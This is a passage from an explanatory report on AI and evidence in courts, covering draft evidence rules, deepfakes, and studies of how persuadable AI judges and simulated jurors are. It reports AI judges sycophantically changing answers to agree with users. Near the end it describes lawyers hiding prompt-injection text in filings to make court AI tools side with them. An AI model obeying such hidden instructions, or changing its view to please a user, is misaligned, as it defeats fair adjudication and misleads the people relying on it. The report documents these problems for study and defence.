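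The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) supported the rule's aims but argued that its text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Other critics feared that a rule for AI evidence offered without an expert would encourage parties not to use one. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, Roth answered that "the status quo already allows this". Her reply is persuasive about the original proposal, which would have added requirements where there may now be none. The redraft goes further by making an expert the normal way to meet those requirements.

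The committee also considered a version that would require an expert to testify at trial. Under the version it preferred, an expert might satisfy the judge before trial, and the jury might then see the AI's conclusion with nobody to cross-examine. The note suggests that the judge warn jurors not to assume that output is reliable because a machine produced it. The opponent could also call an expert to attack the output, but many defendants cannot afford one. The stricter version would give the opponent someone to cross-examine, but it would make Rule 707 largely redundant, because Rule 702 already applies when an expert testifies.

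Other commenters wanted standards written specifically for machines. Daniel Capra, the law professor who prepares the committee's drafts as its reporter, objected that AI evidence would then face one set of standards when an expert presented it and another when no expert did. The American College of Trial Lawyers supported applying the standards for expert testimony because AI output often serves the same function.

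AI remains hard to define. The redraft borrows a 2020 statute's definition, which covers machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for goals that people set. Shapiro pointed out that many technologies already common in court combine AI with other software. A broad definition could force parties to prove the reliability of tools that nobody seriously questions, and a narrow one could soon be out of date.

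### An AI victim at a sentencing

On 1 May 2025, Christopher Pelkey's family played an AI-generated video of him at an Arizona sentencing hearing for Gabriel Horcasitas, who had shot him dead in a road-rage confrontation in 2021. A jury had convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, had struggled to write a statement about her loss but kept imagining what her brother would say, so she used AI to show him saying it, according to OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him addresses* (2025). Rule 707 would not have covered the video, because it was not a substitute for expert testimony and courts generally relax the rules of evidence at sentencing.

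The AI figure began by explaining that AI had recreated Pelkey from his picture and voice, so the video was not a deepfake. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) reports that the video included real footage of him and called itself "a true representation" of who he was. The figure told Horcasitas, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives." Horcasitas's lawyer, Jason Lamm, told KVIA that the defence had no advance notice that the statement would use AI.

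Judge Todd Lang responded, "I love that AI." The ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing* reports that he also said the message felt genuine and that Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" matched what he had heard about Pelkey's character. Lang sentenced Horcasitas to 10.5 years, a year more than prosecutors had requested. Maura Grossman, a law professor who studies AI evidence, told NPR in a report republished by OPB that the video was less worrying because it was shown to a judge and was not evidence as such.

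On 30 September 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld Horcasitas's conviction but threw out his sentence because Lang had relied on the video, which the court considered unreliable, according to CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video*. Horcasitas will get a new sentencing hearing.

Lang knew from the disclosure that AI had made the video, but he still mistakenly credited Pelkey with forgiveness that Wales had imagined for him. If Wales had read the same words aloud as her own guess at what Pelkey would say, the judge would have found it easier to remember that they were hers. Nobody can be sure whether the video made Lang more lenient or harsher, since its message was forgiving but the sentence was longer than prosecutors had requested.

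### Fakes presented as real

In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a California housing dispute, self-represented plaintiffs submitted a video of a supposed witness. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed the witness's flat voice and repeated facial expressions, concluded that the video was a deepfake and dismissed the case. A better deepfake might have no flaws that a judge could notice.

Federal Rule 901 does little to keep out a convincing fake. The party offering a recording needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine, and testimony from someone who recognises the people in it is usually sufficient. By 2024, Grossman and Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, had proposed a stricter rule for deepfakes. Grimm argued that courts had "never [had] fake evidence that so many people could produce so convincingly", according to Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake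 Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*.

The committee has since drafted its own rule, Rule 901(c). Under this draft, a party who claims that generative AI fabricated an item must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party offering the item must then persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

Suppose a shop owner sues a former employee for theft and offers a phone video that appears to show her taking cash from the till. She says the video is fake. Under the draft, she would have to notify the owner before trial, unless the judge excused her, and then support her claim. She might show that the file's timestamp falls on an evening when the shop was closed and that the owner has produced only a copy.

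If the judge thinks a reasonable person could conclude from that evidence that the recording was fabricated, the owner has to respond. Testimony from a colleague who recognises the employee will not ordinarily be enough, because a good fake would fool the colleague too. The owner might do better with the phone that holds the original recording, proof that its clock was wrong, and till records that show cash missing at the relevant time.

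| What the two sides present | Rule 901 now | Draft Rule 901(c) |
|---|---|---|
| The employee only says that the video is fake | Jury sees it | Jury sees it |
| She offers signs of fabrication, and the owner has only the colleague | Jury sees it | Judge will ordinarily exclude it |
| She offers the same signs, and the original recording persuades the judge | Jury sees it | Jury sees it |

The draft changes the result only in the second situation. Capra identified a similar case in the Eastern District of Virginia, where a witness's testimony was enough to authenticate a video despite a credible deepfake claim. In the last situation, the employee could still try to convince the jury that the video is fake, much as a defendant whose confession has been admitted by a judge can still tell jurors that the police coerced it.

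### What would count as a sign of fabrication

Shapiro asked how a challenger could pass the first step if nobody can detect the best fakes. Capra suggested looking at the circumstances, such as which device an item came from and which genuine files surround it. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he listed eight possible signs of a fake in a September 2026 memo. They include inconsistent timestamps, odd or missing metadata (the data a device stores with a file), a missing original, gaps in the record of who held the file, and independent evidence that contradicts the file.

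Brinsa points out that at most two of the eight are things a person could see or hear in the recording. The rest concern its history or other evidence, which favours people and organisations with good records. A company with archived security footage can usually produce the original and a log of who opened it. A tenant who received a clip through a messaging app may have only a compressed copy without its metadata. If the landlord produced some evidence that the clip was fabricated, the court could exclude a genuine video because the tenant lacked the records to support it.

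The committee has also not settled how much a sworn denial should count. Furman suggested that a defendant might pass the first step fairly easily, for instance by swearing that he was not the person in the video. Capra replied that the judge would still have to find the statement sufficient. Accepting a bare denial under oath would let anyone willing to lie force the other side to prove authenticity at the higher standard, but requiring more evidence could leave an honest person who was home alone at the time with no way to start an inquiry. The draft would work better if its note explained when a sworn denial needs supporting evidence.

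### Genuine evidence dismissed as fake

Deepfakes also make it easier to deny real recordings. Scholars call this benefit to dishonest people the "liar's dividend". In one criminal case that the committee discussed, a defendant claimed that a video of him committing a sexual assault was a deepfake. The court let the jury decide how much weight to give the video.

The draft's first step is mainly a defence against such claims. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 videos offered in court are fake, and that opponents challenge all 10 as well as 5% of the 990 genuine ones. About 50 of the roughly 60 challenges would concern genuine videos. A rule that required full proof after every unsupported accusation would therefore mostly burden people whose evidence is genuine.

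Lawyers may also try to make jurors distrust recordings in general. The draft relies on judges' existing powers to stop this. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to let the defence demonstrate how easily someone could fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a federal court in New York set aside a verdict after defence counsel told jurors, without basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". Judges cannot use these powers to control the doubts that jurors already have from watching fakes at home.

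Shapiro feared that a special rule would encourage deepfake claims. A defendant might raise one at the last minute and force prosecutors to stop the trial and find an expert. Requiring advance notice might not help, she said, because judges hesitate to make criminal defendants reveal their strategy. Capra replied that prosecutors would face the higher standard only after a real showing of fabrication. How well that answers her concern depends on what judges accept as a real showing, and in particular on whether a sworn denial is enough.

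### Why the committee has waited

The committee has held back draft Rule 901(c) mainly because few courts have dealt with deepfakes. In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, surveyed the federal trial judges, and 931 (45%) replied. Only 15 of them (1.6%) reported a deepfake challenge. Most of those 15 had seen just one, according to Brinsa. Among judges who had seen none, 82% said they would require some initial evidence before considering a claim of fabrication, as the draft would, and a narrow majority favoured changing the rules.

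The survey counted challenges, so it missed any fake that nobody questioned. One judge described a person who faced criminal charges because of fabricated audiovisual evidence. Brinsa traced the case to a federal court in Texas, where a confidential informant had supplied the material. The government later dropped the charges, and the informant pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that the informant used generative AI, but the case shows that a fabrication can lead to an indictment without any ruling on authenticity. The survey also excluded state courts, which hear family disputes. A Virginia state judge has called those cases a hotbed for fabricated images.

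Some committee members thought existing rules were adequate because judges have long dealt with forged signatures and edited photographs, and knowingly offering a fake is a crime. Furman agreed that courts have handled forgeries well but thought deepfakes were different because they are easy to make, hard to detect and especially persuasive when jurors can see or hear them. One member replied that the draft could be unfair in another way, by imposing different obligations on prosecutors and defendants.

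As a compromise, the committee decided to refine the draft and keep it ready in case the problem grew. This would save little more than drafting time, because federal rulemaking is so slow that even a finished draft would take effect more than two years after the committee decided courts needed it. This delay is a strong reason to seek public comment early, since the committee can withdraw a proposal after publishing it, as its handling of Rule 707 shows.

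The committee postponed both AI rules to a meeting in Boston on 15 October 2026, where it could question technical experts and lawyers. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* described the meeting's purpose as deciding whether either rule was necessary and, if so, how to make it workable. Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, told the committee that she did not expect a scientific method for detecting AI images to exist in the future. Companies put hidden watermarks in their models' output, but each has its own system, so no single check covers them all. Devin Norder, a product director at Meta, said people cannot distinguish recent models' output from authentic media.

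These predictions strengthen the case for examining a recording's history, because a closer look at the recording itself may reveal nothing. They also support Shapiro's doubt that judges would spot fakes better than jurors. The better argument for giving judges the decision is that they can order a party to hand over the phone or the original file before the jury sees anything.

The meeting does not seem to have brought either rule much closer to adoption. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. It cited the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. If the committee published a rule in the summer of 2027, the rule would take effect in December 2029 on the usual timetable.

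### Louisiana's duty on lawyers

Louisiana regulated lawyers instead of changing the test for admitting evidence. Act 250, in force since 1 August 2025, requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before offering it to a court. If a lawyer knew or should have known that evidence was false or artificially manipulated, offering it without disclosing this breaks the law.

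The Louisiana duty applies earlier than the federal draft Rule 901(c), which would apply only after an opponent notices a problem and gathers evidence of it. A Louisiana lawyer has to ask questions while the client is in the office and the phone may still hold the original. The duty resembles Rule 11's requirement of a reasonable inquiry before signing. It assigns the work to the person who can do it most easily, and it also protects opponents who would never have suspected a fake.

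If a fake has no visible flaws, watching the video carefully will not expose it. A diligent lawyer would have to ask who recorded the video, on what device and who has held the file since, and a client who made the fake can lie about all of that. An honest lawyer could then offer a deepfake without breaking the law, and the judge would still apply the low standard for authenticity. The duty to inquire also covers only lawyers, so it would not have applied to the plaintiffs in *Mendones*, who did not have a lawyer.

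## How persuasive AI-written legal text is

A brief that passes every check on its citations and evidence can still mislead a court, because skilful writing can make a weak case look strong. Whether AI makes this more common depends on how well it writes arguments and how easily good writing sways the reader. Researchers have tested law professors, lay people and AI judges, but have done very little testing with human judges.

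### Law professors as readers

For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Nyarko, Salinas and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 American law professors to write 40 questions that students in a contracts course might ask. The professors and AI systems including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM answered the questions, according to a Reuters report in a beSpacific post of the same title. The professors then compared the answers in pairs, without knowing who or what had written them, and chose the one in each pair that would help a student more.

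In 2,918 comparisons, the professors preferred the AI answer 75% of the time. The AI systems did about as well as the best of the 16 professors. The professors flagged 12% of their colleagues' answers and 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful to students, for instance because an answer might mislead.

Stanford University's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study* reports that the researchers matched the AI answers to the human ones in length and structure, so the professors were not simply rewarding longer or tidier text. The 2,918 comparisons all come from the same 40 questions and 16 readers, so the result is less certain than that number might suggest. But the preference for the AI answers was consistent across professors and, at 75%, well above an even split.

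Sarath Sanga, a Yale professor and co-author, said the study tested whether AI could meet the standard lawyers use to evaluate each other's arguments, and that it could. That claim goes further than the design supports, because the study tested tutoring rather than advocacy. A good tutor explains both sides of a difficult point, while an advocate has to choose the side that helps the client, make it look right, and face an opponent's reply. The questions also identified the legal issue in advance, as in the benchmarks that Lou and Shin criticise. The professors were choosing what would help a student learn, so the study doesn't show whether an AI answer would have changed their minds about who should win a case.

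The study shows that AI can explain basic contract law clearly, accurately and concisely. A brief needs this as well as a strategy and an answer to the other side.

### Lawyers, lay people and judges as readers

No published study appears to have measured whether AI-written briefs change the decisions of sitting judges. Such a study would be hard to run on real cases, because a court decides each case only once. Researchers could instead give retired judges the same case file with either a lawyer's brief or an AI-written one, chosen at random, and compare their rulings.

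In the closest evidence from real courts, Cohen-Sasson found that judges dismissed self-represented plaintiffs' complaints more often when the complaints showed signs of AI drafting, though weaker claims may explain the difference.

Experienced advocates have offered opinions and demonstrations instead. In *Are AI-generated briefs persuasive?*, Moskovitz (2026) argues that AI can write a well-researched and logically organised appeal brief, but that experienced appellate lawyers are still better at strategy, persuasion and anticipating what will move a particular judge. Moskovitz has long experience of the work, but he also has a commercial interest in the answer because he directs a team that writes appeals.

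Adam Unikowsky, who has argued 13 cases in the US Supreme Court, was impressed by how a language model handled one of them. According to *AI in the Courtroom*, he gave the model the briefs from the case, asked it the questions the justices had asked him, and had a clone of his voice read out its answers. The experiment shows that AI can answer hard questions fluently, but no judge rated the answers, so it doesn't show that AI would have won more votes than he did.

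There is more research on lay readers, but most of it concerns politics. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports that people are more open to views they oppose when they believe the argument comes from AI, partly because they assume AI isn't trying to persuade them. That advantage would probably disappear in court, where everyone knows that a brief comes from someone who wants to win, even if AI wrote it.

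### AI systems that grade legal writing

Human experts are expensive, so researchers often ask an AI system to grade legal writing instead. *BRIEFME* (Woo, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) used one to score section headings in US Supreme Court briefs. A good heading states its section's argument in a sentence, and judges may read the headings first. The grader, OpenAI's o3-mini, gave GPT-4o's headings an average of 4.3 out of 5 and those by the lawyers who wrote the briefs about 3.4. The lawyers' average included weak headings that the researchers later removed from their dataset.

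The researchers wanted to check the AI grader against human experts. But the experts often disagreed, and some gave such generic reasons for their scores that the researchers suspected them of using AI. One of the researchers then reviewed both sets of ratings and judged the AI grader more reliable. This is weak evidence that GPT-4o writes better headings than Supreme Court advocates, especially since OpenAI made both GPT-4o and the grader.

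The systems did much worse on tasks with a definite answer. The researchers removed one heading from a brief's table of contents and asked models where an argument was missing. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B found the right place only 18% of the time. When the researchers hid a citation, the best search method included the correct case in its top five suggestions only 31.5% of the time. These systems are now old, but the gap between the two kinds of task matters because a brief that reads well can still lack its most important argument.

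*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) found that an AI grader can also be too generous. Several models sat the written exam for membership of Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears disputes over public contracts. GPT-4o was given the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, then marked their answers. Its scores were far higher than the human examiners', mainly because it gave so much weight to the answers' use of legal provisions and their logical flow, which a model can imitate without getting the law right.

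Nyarko and colleagues are more optimistic. They report that a separate language model could reliably stand in for their professors. This may be because it is easier to choose the better of two short answers than to mark a long exam paper. An AI grader's opinion of a brief is still weak evidence of how a human judge would respond to it, though it is much better evidence of how an AI judge would.

### How persuadability works

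A judge has to be open to persuasion, or there would be no point in hearing both sides. But if a judge always agrees with the better speaker, the outcome depends on which party hired the better lawyer. Persuadability is how much a decision changes with the quality of the advocate when the merits stay the same.

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured how persuadable AI judges (language models asked to decide legal cases) are. They began with 15 appeals in which the human judges had disagreed, five each from US federal appeals courts, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and the Irish Supreme Court. A dissent suggests that competent lawyers could reasonably decide the case either way. There was therefore no correct result to compare the AI judges' decisions with, whereas experiments on debate, in which two AI systems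 argue before a weaker judge, often use questions with a known answer.

Four AI advocates (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) then wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. The researchers chose these models because early tests had suggested that some were much more persuasive than others. In each trial, an AI judge read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by different advocates, and named a winner. Ten models or pairs of related models served as judges, each in one version with more reasoning and one with less, for a total of 20 configurations and 24,000 trials.

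The advocates argued for randomly chosen sides, so each had the better case about equally often. If an AI judge paid no attention to the quality of the arguments, each advocate should have won about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measured the departure from that with a formula for each pair of advocates:

*p*₂ = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the numbers of trials that each advocate won against the other, and *n* is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials and the other wins 25, the score is (75 − 25)/200, or 0.25. Scores range from 0, when the advocates win equally often, to 0.5, when one always wins. Adding 0.5 to the score gives the stronger advocate's share of wins, 75% in this example.

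The score also gives a rough estimate of the share of cases that depended on the advocate. Suppose the stronger advocate wins a share *f* of cases whichever side it argues, and the other cases come out the same way whoever argues them. The stronger advocate then wins all of the first group and half of the rest, or *f* + (1 − *f*)/2 of the total. Setting this equal to 0.5 + *p*₂ gives *f* = 2*p*₂, so a score of 0.25 means that the choice of advocate decided about half of the cases. The true share could be higher, because any cases in which the weaker advocate happened to do better would offset some of those in which the stronger one did.

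### How much the advocate mattered

The 20 AI judges' scores, averaged over all pairs of advocates, ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the stronger advocate won 58% to 70% of the time. In each judge's most unequal pairing, the stronger advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of the time. By the calculation above, the choice of advocate decided roughly 16% to 40% of cases on average, and about 80% in the most unequal pairing across all judges.

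The lowest scores are partly noise. The formula ignores which advocate won, so luck can only raise a score. With about 100 trials per pair, a judge that decided by coin toss would score about 0.04 on average. Suttle and Lillis found a statistically significant effect for every judge, but the least persuadable judges scored not far above 0.04.

The large commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were in the lower part of the range. With these models as judges, stronger advocates won 60% to 63% of the time on average, and 66% to 79% in the most unequal pairing. Winning 79% of the time is still a large advantage, because human judges found these cases evenly balanced.

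Nobody has run the same test on human judges, and Suttle and Lillis leave that comparison to future work. Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges “too persuadable”* quotes Suttle as calling the extent of the persuasion "striking" and undesirable. He also points out that a persuadable judge, human or artificial, favours whoever can pay for the best advocate. Human judges do respond to good advocacy, or clients would not pay so much for it. The figures therefore cannot show whether the quality of the lawyer would matter more or less if one of these models replaced a human judge.

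The experiment may also overstate or understate what would happen in practice. Real briefs are much longer than 300 words, and real advocates reply to each other, which gives a weaker party's lawyer a chance to expose a clever but bad argument. But a party could also have an AI advocate write hundreds of versions of its brief and file the best one, while the advocates in the experiment wrote five for each side.

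### Firm judgement and inability to compare

A low score looks like a good sign, because it suggests that the judge decides on the merits. But an AI judge could also get a low score because it cannot tell a strong argument from a weak one. Suttle and Lillis ran further tests to separate these explanations. The table gives results for six of the 20 judges, using the trials in which advocates received only the facts and the legal question:

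| AI judge | Stronger advocate wins, on average | Stronger advocate wins, most unequal pair | Result changes when the order is reversed | Answer changes after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, more reasoning | 61% | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 60% | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1, more reasoning | 61% | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 69% | 90% | 16% | 76% |
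| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with reasoning | 70% | 85% | 27% | 82% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 63% | 58% | 82% |

For the fourth column, the researchers repeated the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 but swapped the order of the parties and their arguments. The order has no legal significance, yet swapping it changed between 11% and 58% of results, depending on the judge. Of the 20 judges, three consistently favoured the party that came first and five the party that came second.

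GPT-5-nano changed its answer in 58% of trials, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. Its answers didn't consistently favor either position, so they were close to random, which explains why the model seemed so hard to persuade.

Some of the changes in the other models' answers also have little to do with order, because a model may answer differently when it reads the same prompt twice. When given no arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which replaced Gemini 3 Pro in the later tests, gave its usual answer to a case 92% of the time. Two runs of such a model would disagree between 8% and 15% of the time, depending on how its unusual answers are spread over the cases. Reversing the order changed 11% of its results, which is within that range, so the order may have had no effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time, which implies disagreement of 3% to 6%. Reversing the order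 changed 18% of its results, which chance alone is unlikely to explain.

For the last column, the AI judges first decided each case without arguments. They then read the facts again with a single argument, written by GPT-5.1, for the side they had ruled against. The large commercial models changed their answers only 7% to 19% of the time. Most of the small models changed theirs 70% to 86% of the time, and the large DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download and run, changed theirs just as often.

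Together, the two tests distinguish two kinds of low score. Gemini 3 Pro seems to have answered largely independently of the arguments, since neither their order nor a one-sided argument often changed its answer. GPT-5-nano had a similar score when given both sides, but it accepted almost any argument when given only one, so it had no good way to choose between two.

In another version of the test, the prompt showed each model its own earlier answer before the opposing argument. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with more reasoning then changed its answer 55% of the time, up from 11%. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. Sycophancy should matter less when both sides file a brief, because the model has no single user to agree with. But it could matter a great deal when a judge disagrees with a model's answer and tells it why, because the model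 might adopt the judge's view even when its first answer was better.

### What persuades an AI judge

A judge is sometimes right to be swayed by an advocate. If one advocate finds a good legal point that the other missed, a judge who changes sides has learned something. But a judge who prefers the more fluent of two arguments that make the same points has been influenced by style.

To estimate how much the substance mattered, the researchers gave some advocates a summary of the arguments lawyers had made in the real case. This should have helped the weaker advocates catch up if they had been losing because they missed important points. It helped only slightly, as the average gap between advocates shrank for 14 of the 20 judges, but never by a statistically significant amount.

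A more direct test had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argue against itself, with only one side given the summary. The side with the summary won more often before all four AI judges, in 51% to 68% of trials. The summary helped GPT-4o more than GPT-5.1. These results do not show that style accounts for the rest of the difference between advocates. The models may have already produced most of the arguments without the summary, and an advocate can also show legal skill in how it orders its points and applies them to the facts.

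There is some evidence that substance matters more than this test suggests. Language models have learned more about American law than about Irish law, so a good advocate should be able to use more real legal knowledge in an American case. In 34 of 40 comparisons, the choice of advocate made more difference in the American cases than in the Irish cases. But with only five cases from each country, differences between individual cases could produce the same pattern.

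Suttle and Lillis also asked two law graduates to read 180 pairs of arguments and pick the argument in each pair that was more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on only 100 pairs, compared with about 90 expected by chance. Both ranked GPT-5.1 highest, as the AI judges did. But the AI judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, while one graduate ranked Gemini 3 Pro last and the other ranked Claude Sonnet 4.5 last.

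AI judges may therefore be responding to something that human lawyers do not value. The evidence is weak because each graduate saw each advocate only 90 times, so the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. GPT-4o scored 44% and 49%, but its true ranking could still be last. The low agreement is a problem for the whole field because it means two readers are far too few to establish which brief is better.

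AI judges may favor arguments based on the wording of a statute or contract. Submissions that relied mainly on the text did better than those that relied mainly on its purpose. GPT-5.1, the most successful advocate, made text its main argument 35% of the time, compared with 14% to 27% for the others. Relying on text may be a good strategy, or advocates may turn to purpose when the text is against them. The researchers warn that their data cannot separate these two explanations.

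Among the AI judges, all four versions of Qwen favoured the advocate who made more separate arguments, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the one who made fewer. An advocate who knew which model would read a brief could adjust the number of arguments to suit it.

### Simulated jurors

Some American lawyers now rehearse trials in front of AI jurors, which are language models playing people such as a retired teacher or a shop owner. This costs far less than paying groups of people to listen to a case and explain their reactions, as the lawyers used to do. The practice makes sense only if AI jurors respond to arguments as people do.

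Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, tested how persuasive simulated jurors find AI-written statements by defendants. GPT-5.4 invented 500 criminal cases in which a defendant had a plausible excuse, such as self-defence, and wrote statements of about 15 sentences appealing to the jurors' sympathy. A practising lawyer reviewed the material. Twenty models then played 12 jurors with different backgrounds and politics, and decided the cases with and without the statement, producing 432,000 verdicts. Wu scored each verdict from 0 for an acquittal to 15 for the most serious crime.

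The statements left between 68% and 86% of verdicts unchanged, depending on the model, even though the instructions told the jurors to pay special attention to what the defendant said. When verdicts changed, they often became harsher. On average, the statement made verdicts more lenient with five models and harsher with the other 15. The average changes were all small, from 0.55 points more lenient with Gemini 3 Flash to 0.59 points harsher with Qwen3.

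The AI jurors' explanations suggest that a statement can backfire because jurors sometimes read regret as an admission of guilt. But a statement can also help, as when a Gemini 3 Flash juror acquitted a woman accused over a murder weapon after she said she had feared retaliation against her family. The jurors were generally more lenient when a defendant's background suited the politics they had been assigned, and this mattered more consistently across models than how moving or remorseful the statement was.

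Wu also tested 12 American lay people on 25 of the cases, in one of the few experiments where people judged a case after reading AI-written advocacy. They chose a verdict, read the defendant's AI-written statement and chose again. The second verdict was the same 70% of the time, lighter 13% of the time and heavier 17% of the time. On average, the statements slightly hurt the defendant. More emotional statements tended to help, while more remorseful ones tended to hurt.

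The experiment did not include statements by human writers, so it cannot show whether AI writes better or worse pleas than a defence lawyer. People may also be reluctant to change a verdict they gave a minute earlier. In a courtroom, people can see and hear the defendant speak, which may make remorse easier to believe.

Wu's conclusion that AI jurors echo what psychologists have found about human ones fairly describes the overall pattern, but a lawyer needs a prediction about a particular statement. On the same 25 cases, the average effect ranged from half a point more lenient with Gemini 3 Flash to nearly a full point harsher with Qwen3. A lawyer would put the client on the stand after rehearsing with Gemini but not after rehearsing with Qwen3. The human average was between the two, but the lawyer could not know beforehand which model was closer to it.

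Other studies give more reason to doubt AI mock jurors. In *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, Harrington and Stillwell gave GPT-4, Claude and Gemini mock trials involving partly redacted confessions. The models repeatedly failed to interpret the evidence as real jurors did. Schweitzer and Salerno (2025), in research summarised by the law firm Holland & Hart, compared several commercial AI mock jurors on two cases. The products' predictions differed widely from people's decisions and from each other, and the same product could give contradictory answers.

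AI jurors can also disagree with a real court. In a mock trial at the University of North Carolina in October 2025, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok unanimously acquitted a Black teenager charged with robbery, according to UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025). The judge in the real juvenile case it was based on had found him guilty. One case cannot show which verdict was right, but it shows why a court would need to know how an AI system reaches its verdicts before relying on them.

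### Where AI already assists decisions

Some courts already use AI to help decide cases, though a person still makes the final decision. In Brazil, the regional labour court in Bahia reviews filings with a tool called Galileu. Legal Futures reported that in June 2026 David Lammy, the British minister responsible for the courts, announced that AI legal assistants would help judges in the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales.

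The position in the United States is harder to establish because, according to Holland & Hart, courts there are taking varied approaches to AI-assisted reading and drafting and do not always make them public. Even where a court must have a policy on generative AI, as in California, a party may not know whether a model has summarised its brief.

A few American judges have openly described using AI chatbots. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), Judge Kevin Newsom of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit wrote a separate opinion about asking chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". He suggested that chatbots might help judges find the ordinary meaning of words, though the case did not depend on the answer to the trampoline question.

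In arbitration, the parties hire a private decision-maker. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely through documents. The AI drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator reviews before issuing it.

*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) argues that judges could use AI to work out what the parties to a contract would have agreed on a point they forgot to cover. To keep each side from looking for a model that gives the answer it wants, the article proposes a "choice-of-model" clause, in which the parties name a model when they sign the contract, before either knows what the dispute will be about.

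Such a clause would stop the parties from choosing a model that favors them after a dispute begins, but the better-funded side could still test its arguments on the named model before filing them. The model may also be unavailable by the time a dispute arises. Suttle and Lillis had to switch to a newer version of Gemini partway through their research because Google withdrew the one they started with, and many contracts last far longer than a research project.

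The results on order suggest that a court asking a model which side should win could ask twice, reversing the order of the parties the second time, and disregard the answer if it changes. This would almost immediately reveal the sensitivity to order of a judge like GPT-5-nano, but it would not help against an advocate who is persuasive whether they go first or second.

### Hidden text in filings

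Some filers have tried to influence courts' AI tools without argument, by putting text in court documents that human readers cannot see but software may read as an instruction. Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026) describes a Brazilian court that fined two lawyers whose petition contained hidden instructions telling the court's AI tools not to challenge it. OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026) reports a similar attempt in Bahia, where the Galileu tool detected the hidden text and the court sanctioned the lawyer.

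The first confirmed attempt at prompt injection in an American court came in July 2026, according to Ifrah Law. Matthew Elliot, who was suing the New York Bariatric Group in Connecticut without a lawyer, filed a motion asking the court to rule for him by default. Judge Walter Spader noticed hidden text in the motion, meant to make any AI system agree with Elliot. The court does not use AI, so the text could not have influenced the ruling, according to OECD's *Plaintiff Sanctioned for Attempted AI Prompt Injection in Connecticut Court* (2026), but the judge still sanctioned Elliot.

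EDRM's *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (2026) quotes a court that needed no special rule on AI to sanction a plaintiff for hiding instructions in a filing. The court relied on the duty of candour and its power to protect its own proceedings. Filings depend on the premise that "what the reader sees is what the filer wrote", and hidden instructions violate that premise. The court also compared them to a secret conversation with the judge. Opponents cannot answer a message they do not know about, so hidden text defeats the adversarial system even if it contains nothing false.

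These are only the attempts that someone noticed. Others may have gone unnoticed because neither the court nor the opponent looked for hidden text. Software can at least help detect it, as Galileu did in Bahia.

A filer who influences an AI tool openly is much harder to object to. A lawyer may lawfully choose how many arguments to make and which to put first, and may rewrite a brief until a particular model's output favors it. If a court announces which model it uses, every party that can afford to will test its briefs on that model. But if the court keeps the model secret, the parties cannot find out whether they lost because of a weakness in the tool.

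## What courts show about overseeing AI advocates

Judges usually know less about a case than the advocates who argue it, and the advocates want to win. AI developers face a similar problem when a system produces work that people cannot fully check. Some researchers have proposed having a second AI system argue against the first, with a weaker judge deciding between them. Since the 1980s, economists have studied when a person who knows less than the interested parties can still reach the right decision.

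### When interested parties reveal the facts

Suppose a tenant sues a landlord over water damage. The loss is $2,000, $6,000 or $10,000, each equally likely, and the landlord has a surveyor's report that gives the correct figure. The landlord can show the report to the judge or keep quiet, but cannot alter it. The judge wants to award the actual loss.

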